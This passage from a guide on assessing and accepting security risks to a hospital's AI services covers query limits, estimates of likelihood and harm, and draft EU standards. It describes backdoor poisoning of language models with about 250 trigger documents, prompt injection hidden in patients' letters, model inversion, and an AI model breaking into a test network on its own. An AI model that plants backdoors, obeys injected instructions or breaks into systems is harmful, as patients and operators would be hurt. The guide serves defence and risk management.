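Many research papers assumed that attackers could make more queries than many deployed systems allow. Of 11 papers on evasion without access to the model, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents had a limit in that range. Deployed systems more often allowed no queries at all (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 16%) or an unlimited number (also about 16%). A team that finds an attack in the research literature should therefore compare the number of queries it took with the limit in its own system. If there is no limit, the hospital could easily set one, which would make many published attacks on its diagnosis model impractical.

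Respondents who knew more about AI security did not restrict access more than the others did. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or type of application may determine who gets access. So a skilled security team is not in itself a good reason to rate an attack as unlikely.

The survey is limited evidence for an estimate made today. It measured access, not how often attacks happened. The reported margin of error of about 6% assumes a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America. The answers also predate most AI agents, and prompt injection was not among the six attacks. The figures are still useful for a model like the hospital's diagnosis model, but they are of little use for its language model.

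IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) gives a newer figure, with 13% of organisations reporting a breach of an AI model or application. All of the roughly 600 organisations in the study had already suffered a data breach of some kind, so this figure should not be used as a yearly likelihood for organisations in general. The share among organisations in general must be lower, but the report doesn't show by how much.

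### How 250 documents changed an estimate

A single experiment can overturn a likelihood estimate even when attackers have done nothing new. Before 2025, many people assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a language model's training data to poison it. Larger models learn from more text, so they seemed safer. Most of the poisoning studies that Grosse and colleagues examined altered 10% to 30% of the data, which few outsiders could do.

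Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether larger models require more poisoned documents to attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

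Almost anyone can put 250 pages on the web, so capability and budget are no longer much of an obstacle to this attack. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 30.3% of respondents said they used no public training data. Even a small share of public data, which once seemed too little for an attacker to exploit, may be enough.

However, the experiment does not justify giving every model the highest rating. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that subtly changes medical advice may be harder to plant. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones, and an attacker still has to get the pages into the training set and past any filters. The result gives the hospital a reason to raise its estimate of how likely it is that its language model or guideline search model is poisoned, since other people trained both on large amounts of text. The hospital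 can't draw firm conclusions from it about the diagnosis model, which is a different type of model and was trained on patient records.

### The falling cost of a skilled attack

The scarcity of skilled attackers, on which estimates of likelihood often rest, is now a much weaker reason to consider an attack unlikely if it begins with a break-in. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from a simulated company network named Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol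 never succeeded.

The network was a hard target. The AI Security Institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network contained no planted route for an attacker.

In other respects the test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The 168 dollars covers only the use of the model. An attacker would also need a model without safeguards and would risk discovery with every attempt.

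Attackers may not have to wait long for a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that such models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in the AI Security Institute's tests. If that gap held, criminals could have a comparable model between about March and June 2027. The institute cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in performance, so it makes more sense to use these dates as a reason to review the estimate in spring than to treat them as a forecast.

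Tests on other targets gave more mixed results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

Evidence from real attacks has changed within weeks, so a likelihood estimate made in October 2026 would have been out of date by December. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was uncovering large numbers of software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said that the tools were cheap to run and could run continuously, but exploited no new kinds of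 weakness. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later tools might be stealthier.

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public record of attacks carried out with AI, usually against ordinary software. It lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. The AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, compared with 13 in 2025. These figures are evidence about attackers' capability, not about how often anyone attacks AI systems. According to the site, they also cover only attacks that people noticed and wrote up.

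Making attack skills easier to acquire changes only some of the factors in an estimate. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The hospital should therefore leave its estimates of motive roughly as they were and reassess every threat that it rated unlikely because an outsider would have to break in first. These threats include theft of the diagnosis model's weights and an outsider's changes to the guideline index. A patient can hide instructions in a letter without breaking in, so the Zero Energy result barely affects the estimate for that threat.

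### Estimating harm

The asset inventory lists what would happen if someone disclosed or altered each asset, or blocked access to it. To estimate the harm from these entries, the team asks how many people an attack would affect, how long it would go unnoticed, and whether the damage is reversible. The OWASP guide separates direct consequences, such as corrupted data or downtime, from indirect ones, such as regulatory penalties and lost reputation. It also notes that the scale of AI systems often magnifies harm.

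The harm from an attack depends heavily on how long it takes to discover. Suppose the hospital's service answers 40 questions a day about a drug, and someone changes the recommended dose in the guidelines. About 40 replies will be wrong if a doctor spots the error the next morning, and about 1,200 if it takes a month. A hospital that never checks its guidelines should use the larger number in its estimate.

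The team should estimate the harm in both a typical case and a bad but realistic one, because the two can differ a hundredfold. It should list harm to patients and the hospital's own losses in separate columns, since a single total would not show who bears the harm.

### Combining the two in a colour-coded matrix

Most organisations combine likelihood and harm in a matrix, also called a heat map. The team puts each risk into a row for likelihood and a column for harm, and the colour of the cell gives the priority. A small version might look like this:

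| Likelihood in a year | Harm under €100,000 | €100,000 to €1 million | Over €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 10% to 50% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Under 10% | Green | Green | Yellow |

Suppose that a chatbot attack has a 12% chance of happening in a year and would cost €120,000. It falls in the middle cell, which is yellow. A theft of training data has a 9% chance and would cost €900,000, so it falls in the cell below, which is green. The matrix gives the chatbot attack priority. Multiplying likelihood by cost gives the opposite order:

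- **Chatbot attack:** 0.12 × €120,000 = €14,400 a year
- **Data theft:** 0.09 × €900,000 = €81,000 a year

The data theft is more than five times as large a risk, but the matrix ranks it lower because all risks in the same cell get the same rating. A cost of €120,000 counts the same as one of €900,000, while the small difference between a likelihood of 9% and one of 12% changes the colour.

Louis Anthony Cox, a US risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix is especially unreliable when the more likely risks are the less harmful ones, as in this example, and that it can then do worse than ranking at random. This pattern is common in security, where small incidents happen much more often than disasters.

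The colours can also make the less valuable improvement look better. Reducing the chance of the chatbot attack from 12% to 9% saves the organisation €3,600 a year and turns the risk green. Reducing the chance of data theft from 9% to 1% saves €72,000 a year, but that risk was already green, so its colour doesn't change.

Cox proposed a minimum condition that a team can check in a few minutes: every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. The matrix above fails because a 51% chance of losing €110,000 is red, with an expected loss of about €56,000 a year, while the data theft is green, with an expected loss of €81,000 a year. Changing the middle cell of the bottom row from green to yellow fixes this. The chatbot attack and the data theft, which the matrix had ranked wrongly, then share a colour, so the team has to compare the underlying estimates to see which is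 larger.

Even so, a matrix is reasonable for a first sort of the risks. It is quick to use, people outside the security team understand it, and it can include harms that people are reluctant to express in money. It becomes a problem when an organisation keeps only the colour ratings and discards the estimates behind them.

### Multiplying frequency by loss

FAIR replaces the colours with an estimate of how often a loss will occur and how large it will be. The Open Group, an industry standards body, publishes the method as an open standard and also lists a guide to using it together with ISO/IEC 27005. In simplified form, the calculation has two steps:

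1. Attempts per year × share of attempts that succeed = successful attacks per year
2. Successful attacks per year × loss from each = expected loss per year

If a company expects four attempts a year to plant instructions in its email assistant, and one in ten succeeds at a cost of €50,000 each time, its expected loss is 4 × 0.1 × €50,000 = €20,000 a year.

Attackers' numbers, access to the system, motive and risk of being caught affect how many attacks they attempt. The share that succeeds depends on their capability and the system's susceptibility. When a fact changes, a team can see which number to update. For example, if a closed pilot opens to the public, the team would update the number of attempts.

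The share of attempts that succeed is easy to misjudge for AI systems. Copying the prompt injection success rate from a supplier's tests into the formula would give a precise but largely meaningless result. The rate can serve as a starting point if the team widens it into a range.

Expected loss helps a company decide what to spend on security. A control that costs €5,000 a year and halves the company's expected loss of €20,000 a year is worth buying. But expected loss doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing €20 million also gives an expected loss of €20,000 a year, but losing €20 million might close the company, while the occasional loss of €50,000 would not.

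### Simulating over ranges

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how much yearly losses could vary, which a single average does not. The team gives a range for each input. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the loss for one simulated year, and repeats this thousands of times. The legal advisory firm that tried out ThreatFinderAI used this kind of simulation to estimate the losses that would remain with its controls in place.

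Suppose that the chance of a successful attack in a year lies somewhere between 2% and 20%, that its cost lies between €100,000 and €2 million, and that every value within each range is equally likely. With at most one attack a year, the simulation would give roughly these results:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Average loss per year | €115,500 |
| Years without any loss | 89% |
| Years with a loss above €1 million | 6% |

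Multiplying the two midpoints, 11% and €1.05 million, gives the same average. But only the spread shows that the organisation has about a one-in-seventeen chance each year of losing more than €1 million, and an organisation with €500,000 in reserve needs to know that.

This example is simple enough to work out by hand. Simulation becomes worthwhile when a team combines many risks, or when small losses are much more likely than large ones. Spreadsheet software is enough to run the simulation.

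A simulation's output can look more reliable than it is. Simulating ten thousand years adds no information to the ranges the team entered, and people tend to make those ranges too narrow. Many simulations also treat risks as independent when they share a cause. If a newly published attack works against a supplier's language model, every product that uses the model becomes easier to attack in the same week. A simulation that treats the risks to those products as independent will greatly underestimate the chance of a very bad year.

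### When a precise figure misleads

For many attacks on AI systems there is almost no data on frequency, and an organisation's own short record without incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare. If the hospital has run its service for two years and seen no attack, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 a year at the 95% confidence level, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of two years without an attack (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). This limit also assumes that the hospital would have noticed every attack, which is doubtful for an attack designed to stay hidden.

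A figure such as "3.7% a year" is misleading if nobody could explain why it isn't 1% or 15%, because readers will assume it was measured. Precise figures are also misleading for attacks that only researchers have carried out, or that depend on what one particular person might do. In these cases the team should record a broad band and the reasons for it. The team should define each band in numbers, because one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1% and another 30%.

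The hospital could use the bands from the matrix, so that low means under 10% a year, medium 10% to 50%, and high over 50%. Its record might then look like this:

| Threat | Likelihood and main reason | Harm | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passages in the guideline index | Low to medium: any employee could do it, but few have a motive | Very high, as wrong advice could reach every clinic | A break-in, or new limits on who can edit |
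| Instructions hidden in a patient's letter | Low to medium: anyone can try cheaply, but most patients gain nothing | High, though usually for one patient | A published attack, or a new version of the language model |
| Model inversion against the diagnosis model | Low: it takes skill and many queries | High, as a diagnosis could leak | A free tool for the attack, or the removal of query limits |
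| Altered symptoms that produce a chosen diagnosis | Medium to high: it takes no skill, and a false insurance claim can pay | Low to medium, mostly a loss for an insurer | Insurers relying more, or less, on the results |

The altered symptoms would rank first on likelihood alone, but the hospital has good reason to put the guideline index first, because the possible harm is much greater and the likelihood is not negligible. The order of the two in the middle is debatable, and the hospital should note this in the record.

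The entries also need the date, the names of the people who made the estimate and the grade of evidence from the previous step. The grade is needed because a likelihood of "low" graded "confirmed" means that someone has seen the attack and has reason to think it rare, while "low" graded "possible" may mean only that nobody has looked for the attack.

Before refining an estimate, a team can check whether the lowest and highest plausible values would lead to different decisions. If the hospital would restrict editing of the guideline index whether the likelihood was 2% or 40%, it can do so without estimating further. If the decision does depend on the value, the estimate is worth refining, for example by testing the system, asking the supplier for its incident records or exchanging information with other hospitals.

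## Deciding which risks can be accepted

Once the hospital has estimated its risks, it has to decide what to do about each one. It can reduce most of them, but it can't remove them all. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk may remain and record the reasons so that others can check them.

### Three reasons to take no further action

Many organisations keep a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner and treatment. An entry marked "no action required" can mean three things. The risk may be irrelevant because the attack is impossible in this system or its harm would not matter. The organisation may have accepted the risk untreated because it was already small enough. Or it may have introduced controls and accepted the risk that remains, called the residual risk.

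These decisions need separate reasons because different events can overturn them:

| Decision | Example at the hospital | Reason to record | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relevant | Someone copies the guideline search model through queries | Anyone can download the model | The hospital trains the model further on its own records |
| Accepted untreated | Clinic staff run up costs by using the language model for private letters | The expected cost is €400 a year, and a filter would cost €5,000 | Higher prices, or use so heavy that it slows the service |
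| Accepted after controls | Someone adds false passages to the guideline index | Two pharmacists approve every change, and a test found no other way to edit the index | A failed test, or a new account with editing rights |

The OWASP AI Exchange classifies nearly the same case under two of these headings. Its advice on threat modelling treats model inversion as irrelevant if the training data is not sensitive, but its example of acceptance is an organisation accepting the minimal risk that an attacker will use model inversion to reconstruct publicly available data. Calling an irrelevant risk "accepted" does little harm, although managers who have to sign dozens of such entries may stop reading them. The opposite mistake is worse, because if the hospital files a small but real risk as irrelevant, it will leave that risk out when it considers all the remaining risks together.

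### The four treatments

An organisation can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. OWASP calls reducing a risk "mitigation" and gives the example of checking training data more thoroughly to prevent poisoning. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 defines mitigation more narrowly, as limiting the negative consequences of an incident. Keeping poisoned data out would not count as mitigation under that definition, so "reduce" is the safer word in a record that refers to both documents.

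After a risk has been reduced, somebody still has to accept what remains. OWASP considers a system secure enough when the organisation has transferred, avoided or accepted (with or without controls) every risk it identified.

Avoiding a risk means changing the plan to remove it. OWASP gives the example of not using AI on highly sensitive personal data. Avoidance can also be partial. The hospital could have clinics choose symptoms from a list instead of pasting patients' letters into their questions. Patients could then no longer use a letter to give the AI hidden instructions, but the service would also lose details that might matter for the diagnosis. The hospital has to weigh that loss against the reduced risk.

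According to OWASP, organisations accept a risk when treating it would cost more than the potential impact. This works well if the organisation would suffer the whole impact, but an attack on an AI system often harms other people.

### What a transfer really moves

OWASP lists some very different measures as typical ways to transfer a risk to a third party: insurance, outsourcing, federated learning and transfer learning.

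Insurance transfers some of the financial loss to the insurer. Suppose a leak of patients' diagnoses costs a hospital €900,000 and its policy pays up to €500,000. The hospital still has to pay the remaining €400,000. The leak is as likely as before, unless the insurer required better security, and it exposes the same diagnoses. Insurance is therefore a reasonable treatment for the hospital's financial loss, but it does nothing about the harm to patients.

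Outsourcing moves work and perhaps some of the cost to a supplier. OWASP gives the example of using a cloud service with robust security for training, hosting and storage. This may well reduce the risk if the cloud company protects its servers better than the hospital could. However, a breach would harm the same patients, and the contract may limit what the cloud company has to pay. OWASP notes that an organisation shares responsibility for hosted components with the supplier. If a supplier won't explain how it deals with a risk, OWASP says the customer can accept the risk, add its own protection or find another supplier.

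Federated learning reduces one risk and adds others, but it does not transfer risk to another party. It lets several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. For example, each hospital in a group trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator. This reduces the risk of theft because there is no central collection of records to steal. Each hospital still has to protect its own records, and it faces new risks because another participant could send changes that poison the shared model, and the changes a hospital sends may reveal something about its records. The risk register should therefore list federated learning as a risk reduction, with the new threats beside it.

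Transfer learning seems to be on the list only because of its name. It means adapting a model trained for one task to another task, so it transfers knowledge. If the original model contains a backdoor, the organisation may import the backdoor too.

An organisation can test a proposed risk transfer by asking who would suffer the harm if the attack succeeded the next day. If the transfer would not change the answer, the organisation has not transferred that harm, regardless of who must pay under the contract.

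### Setting the criteria before the assessment

Acceptance criteria specify how much risk may remain. An organisation should set them before it sees the results of its risk assessment. If a team two weeks from launch finds a 12% chance of a serious incident, it will be tempted to decide that anything under 15% is acceptable. If the organisation has already recorded a limit of 5%, the team can still ask for an exception, but it has to do so openly.

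The main European document on such criteria is CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*. It requires providers to set objective criteria for the acceptability of risks but does not specify an acceptable level. There is a good case for this, because the draft has to cover both CV sorting and surgery, and no single level would suit both. The disadvantage is that each provider sets the limit for its own product. The European Ombudsman points out that standards under the AI Act involve "broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate level of safety and protection of rights. Because the draft does not specify a level, it leaves much of that discretion to companies.

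The draft limits this discretion by defining acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so a provider cannot rely only on its own appetite for risk. The contents list places the policy for setting criteria for acceptable risk under management responsibilities, and an annex covers objective evidence for those criteria. The definitions also describe consulting affected people as useful when setting the criteria. If a provider cannot easily reach them, "proxies" such as patients' associations can represent them.

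An objective criterion is one that two assessors would apply in the same way. "We accept low risks" fails this test unless the organisation defines "low". A percentage can fail too if the estimate of likelihood is only a broad band. In such cases a condition that someone can check is often better:

- No single employee can change a medical guideline.
- No instruction hidden in a patient's letter can make the system send data outside the hospital.
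- A doctor sees every suggested diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

The hospital can test each of these conditions and tell clearly when the system fails one. The hospital must still base the conditions on a judgement about harm, because it has to explain why a system that meets them is safe enough.

#### Status of prEN 18228

The draft is slightly behind its cybersecurity counterpart. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission. It went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, the same day as prEN 18282. In Germany the public could comment until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

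The catalogue record from June lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date, eleven weeks after the date planned for prEN 18282. If both dates are met, providers will have the cybersecurity standard before the standard for the process that uses its results. A further delay is possible. ETUC reported that EN 18286, the quality management standard, did not get enough approval in its enquiry.

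### Each risk, and all of them together

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider of a high-risk system to take measures so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is "judged to be acceptable". CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228 assigns that judgement to the provider. It has separate headings for individual and overall residual risk, both for setting the criteria and for evaluating the result.

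Risks need to be judged both individually and together because many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a hospital accepts any single risk with no more than a 1% chance a year of seriously harming a patient, and ten risks remain at exactly that level. If they are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Each risk would meet the limit, yet the hospital would expect serious harm about once in ten years. It therefore needs a second limit for the system as a whole, such as 3% a year.

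The arithmetic only works for risks that are similar in kind and have usable estimates. Whoever makes the overall judgement also has to consider whether several risks fall on the same people, and whether one event, such as the theft of an administrator's password, could cause several of them at once.

### Harm to the organisation and harm to people

The two European drafts define risk differently. prEN 18282 ties cybersecurity risk to harm to an organisation. It does so in a note based on EN ISO/IEC 27000, a standard for information security, which mainly protects organisations' assets. prEN 18228 defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, a definition adapted from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers product safety. The draft counts damage to property only if it can lead to injury or interference with rights, and its scope excludes managing risks to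 organisations.

Suppose an employee at one of the outside clinics uses model inversion to reconstruct a neighbour's psychiatric diagnosis from the hospital's model, and tells the neighbour's employer. The hospital spends €8,000 on investigating the leak and informing the neighbour. If it estimates the chance of such a leak at 2% a year, its expected loss is €160 a year, and hardly any control would be worth buying on that basis. That figure excludes the harm to the neighbour, who may lose their job and can never make the diagnosis secret again.

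Under prEN 18228, there would be harm even if the neighbour told nobody. According to a note to the definition of interference, accessing someone's personal information without consent interferes with their right to privacy, whether or not it causes them any material detriment. According to another note, the person need not know about it. An attack can therefore count fully as harm even if it costs the hospital very little.

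Conversely, a serious cybersecurity risk to the hospital can fall outside prEN 18228 because it harms no patient. For example, an outsider might run up a €60,000 bill on the hospital's language model without slowing the service for anyone.

#### The gap between the two processes

The difference matters most when the security team passes its results to the wider risk management process. If the team considers only harm to the hospital when deciding which risks are relevant, it drops the €160 leak from the list, and the people responsible for patients' rights never see it. Each group has followed its own definition, but nobody has assessed the harm to the patient.

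The drafts do not require this result. prEN 18228 counts cyber threats as possible hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and prEN 18282 also contains the AI Act's broader definition of risk. The safest approach is to keep a risk on the list if it meets either definition and to record the two kinds of harm separately. The security team can then estimate the likelihood, and people who know the patients' situation can judge how serious the harm would be.

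### Who may accept a risk

An organisation may accept a loss that it will bear itself. The hospital's head of IT could reasonably accept the €400 a year for private letters, and its board could accept the chance of the €60,000 bill.

Harm to patients is different because the hospital would be accepting a risk on behalf of people who have not agreed to it and may gain nothing from it. A manager whose budget pays for the controls also has a reason to find the risk acceptable. Someone more senior should therefore make the decision, using criteria that someone else has set and advice from people who can speak for the patients. A clinic's agreement is not enough either, because the clinic would not suffer the harm from the leak.

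Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, providers have to allocate four separate responsibilities for systemic risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, DG CNECT, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The code does not cover the hospital's service, but the hospital can divide responsibility in a similar way. The head of the diagnostic service could own the risk of a leak, the security team could monitor it, the board could oversee the decision, and an internal auditor could check it. A small company may not have four people for this, but it can at least make sure that someone other than the person who accepts a risk also reviews the evidence.

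There are also risks that nobody in the organisation may accept. CEN-CENELEC distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions. The right to privacy is generally a qualified right, so the hospital may be able to justify a small remaining risk of a leak. The prohibition of torture and degrading treatment is absolute, so no saving or benefit could justify limiting it.

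### How strict acceptance should be

The introduction to CEN/CLC/JTC 21's prEN 18282 describes the aim as "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art. The provider should therefore match its effort to the risk and have evidence for its choices.

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Teichmann proposes a more specific test. Teichmann reads Article 9 as requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", the ALARP principle from safety regulation. Under this test, a provider has to keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. If the risk is still unacceptable with state-of-the-art measures, the provider should not deploy the system.

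The strictest position is that providers should reduce risks to people's rights as far as possible, whatever the cost. Article 9 gives this some support, because it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and that requirement doesn't mention cost.

These positions can lead to different decisions. Suppose the hospital considers two controls against the leak of a single diagnosis. It could limit the number of queries from each clinic and, in addition to that limit, use a training method that reduces the influence of any single record.

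| Control | Cost per year | Chance of a leak per year | Hospital's expected saving per year | Cost per leak prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query limit | €500 | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | €120 | About €33,000 |
| New training method | €30,000 | Falls from 0.5% to 0.25% | €20 | €12 million |

If the hospital counted only its own money, it would pay for neither control. Under ALARP, it would have to introduce the query limit, because €33,000 is not grossly disproportionate to the exposure of someone's psychiatric history. It could probably reject the training method, which would cost €12 million per leak prevented. Under the strictest position, it would have to introduce both.

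The result also depends on how many people a leak would affect. If a single leak exposed 5,000 patients, the training method would cost €2,400 per patient protected, and the hospital would find it much harder to call that cost disproportionate.

ALARP seems the most workable of these tests for harm to people. Counting only the provider's own losses ignores the patient, and reducing one risk as far as possible can increase another. For example, if the training method makes the diagnosis model less accurate, patients may get worse treatment. ALARP still requires judgement, because no formula defines "grossly". Teichmann acknowledges that the Act sets no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and that balancing them against the benefits of AI requires political and ethical judgement.

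"Proportionate" in prEN 18282 can be nearly as strict as ALARP if the hospital compares the cost of a control with the harm to everyone affected. It is much weaker if the hospital counts only its own losses, which is another reason to keep those losses separate from harm to others.

#### What counts as the state of the art

The state of the art limits what a provider has to try. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228 defines it as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which does not necessarily include the latest experimental research, so the hospital does not have to install a defence that exists only in a research paper. However, using the best accepted defence does not make the remaining risk acceptable. Good practice against prompt injection still lets some attacks through, and if one of those could injure a patient, the hospital may have to remove the model's ability to cause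 that injury.

### Justifying an alternative measure

Techniques for securing AI are not equally mature or available for every type of system. The introduction to prEN 18282 therefore allows a provider to apply alternative measures if a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider can justify those measures in the technical documentation.

The hospital might find that the new training method makes its diagnosis model miss too many rare diseases. It could instead limit queries and stop showing clinics the model's exact confidence scores, which help an attacker to judge whether a guess is getting closer. Its documentation should then cover:

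- the usual technique and the test results that led the hospital to reject it
- what the alternative does against the same attack, with evidence
- the risk that remains, for the hospital and for patients
- who accepted that risk, and under which criterion

This principle allows a provider to replace a measure but not to omit it. It also refers to maturity and availability, so a provider that rejects an established technique only because of its price has a weaker case. The justification can become outdated, since a technique that is experimental when a system launches may be normal practice two years later.

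## Linking each remaining risk to controls and to those responsible for them

By this stage the hospital has a description of its service, lists of weaknesses and threats, estimates of likelihood and harm, and criteria for the risks it can accept. Different people will have written these at different times. Someone who later asks why two pharmacists have to approve every change to the guideline index would have to search all of them. A single record with one row per risk avoids that search by linking each control to the facts that make it necessary.

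### One row per risk

Each row has nine entries. Two of the hospital's rows, set out as columns to make them easier to read, might look like this:

| Entry | False passages in the guideline index | Instructions hidden in a patient's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstance | Every staff account can reach the index | Clinics paste patients' letters into their questions |
| Asset | The guidelines and the search index built from them | Advice to clinics, and patient details in the request |
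| Vulnerability | Nobody reviewed the edits | The language model can follow instructions in text it reads |
| Threat | An employee, or someone with a stolen password, adds a false passage | A patient plants an instruction |
| Risk level before controls | Likelihood low to medium, harm very high | Likelihood low to medium, harm high |
| Control | Two pharmacists approve every change | Replies appear as plain text without links or images, and a doctor sees every suggestion |
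| Evidence | Test on 3 November: no way to edit the index without approval | Test on 5 November: 200 planted instructions sent no data out, but six changed the advice |
| Residual risk | Low: both pharmacists could miss the same error | Medium: a doctor could miss a subtle change |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist | Head of the diagnostic service |

The documentation clause of prEN 18282 (CEN/CLC/JTC 21) has headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, and technical measures with their testing. It has no heading for an owner, so a team that uses these headings as column titles should add an owner column.

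The OWASP AI Exchange recommends documenting the assessment, the controls chosen, the reasons for choosing them and the evidence that they reduce the risk, and notes that the AI Act makes this mandatory. It describes the Act as more outcome-based than a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, which focuses on controls. The provider therefore has to show that its controls work, as well as list them.

A written rule that pharmacists approve all changes shows only that the rule exists, so a failed attempt to get around it is much better evidence that the control works. Controls that depend on people need testing too. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, requires an organisation that uses human oversight as a control to build and verify technical measures that support it. The hospital could show its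 doctors 20 wrong suggestions for invented patients. If they catch 17, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 62% to 97%, so the hospital should not enter "a doctor checks" as if it removed the risk.

### What a gap in the row reveals

| Gap | Possible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A control with no risk | The threat has gone, someone copied the control from a checklist, or the risk is real and nobody recorded it | Ask who introduced the control before removing it |
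| A risk with no control | Someone accepted the risk, or everyone forgot it | Find the signed acceptance or choose a treatment |
| A control with no evidence | The control may not work | Treat the risk as unreduced until a test has shown otherwise |
| A vulnerability with no threat | No attacker can reach it, or the catalogue lacks the attack | Trace the route on the drawing again |
| The same risk level before and after the control | The control addresses some other weakness | Compare the control with the vulnerability in the same row |
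| No owner | Each team thinks that another is responsible | Settle the owner before launch |

Suppose the hospital pays for a filter that checks uploaded images, although its service accepts none. The filter may be left over from a pilot, in which case the hospital can stop paying for it. But an engineer may have added it because a forgotten test page still accepts images. Removing the filter to tidy up the record would then open a route for attacks that nobody has assessed.

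Sorting the record by control can show where several residual risks depend on the same control. If the doctor's check appears in five rows, those risks depend on the same busy people and all rise together when the hospital is short of staff, even though each row may look acceptable when the team reads it alone.

The record also has to be summarized for people who will never read it in full. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how registers of technology risks can feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. The hospital's board could then see the risk involving the guideline index alongside the risk of a staff shortage or a budget deficit. A summary expressed only in money would leave out most of the harm to patients, so patient harm needs its own line at every level of reporting.

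### Five kinds of action against data poisoning

The control entry often needs more than one measure. Article 15(5) of the AI Act names five kinds of action, and CEN/CLC/JTC 21 uses them as headings in Clause 10 of prEN 18282: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The requirements under these headings are in the paid text. In the ordinary sense of the words, and with "control" in the draft's narrow sense of limiting the consequences, the hospital's measures against poisoned training records could be:

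| Action | Measure for the diagnosis model |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept only the hospital's own records, and limit who can change them |
| Detect | Compare each new batch of records with earlier ones, and test the new model on cases with known diagnoses |
| Respond | Return to the previous model, warn the clinics and keep the suspect records as evidence |
| Resolve | Remove the false records, retrain the model and close the route by which the records got in |
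| Control | Give the service no means of ordering treatment, so that a poisoned suggestion still has to pass a doctor |

Preparation for the later actions has to start before any attack. ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires developers to document where public training data came from, and recommends recording at least the source and the date and time. It also recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. If someone added false records eight months ago and the hospital keeps copies for only three months, it has no clean copy.

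How much to rely on each of the five actions depends on the attack. A hospital can retrain a poisoned model, but it cannot make a leaked diagnosis secret again. For confidentiality attacks, "resolve" can only mean closing the leak and helping the people affected, so prevention matters more.

The draft repeats the five headings for model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The part on generative AI has no such headings and is less than a page long. A provider mainly worried about prompt injection will probably need the OWASP material for details.

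### The hierarchy of risk control

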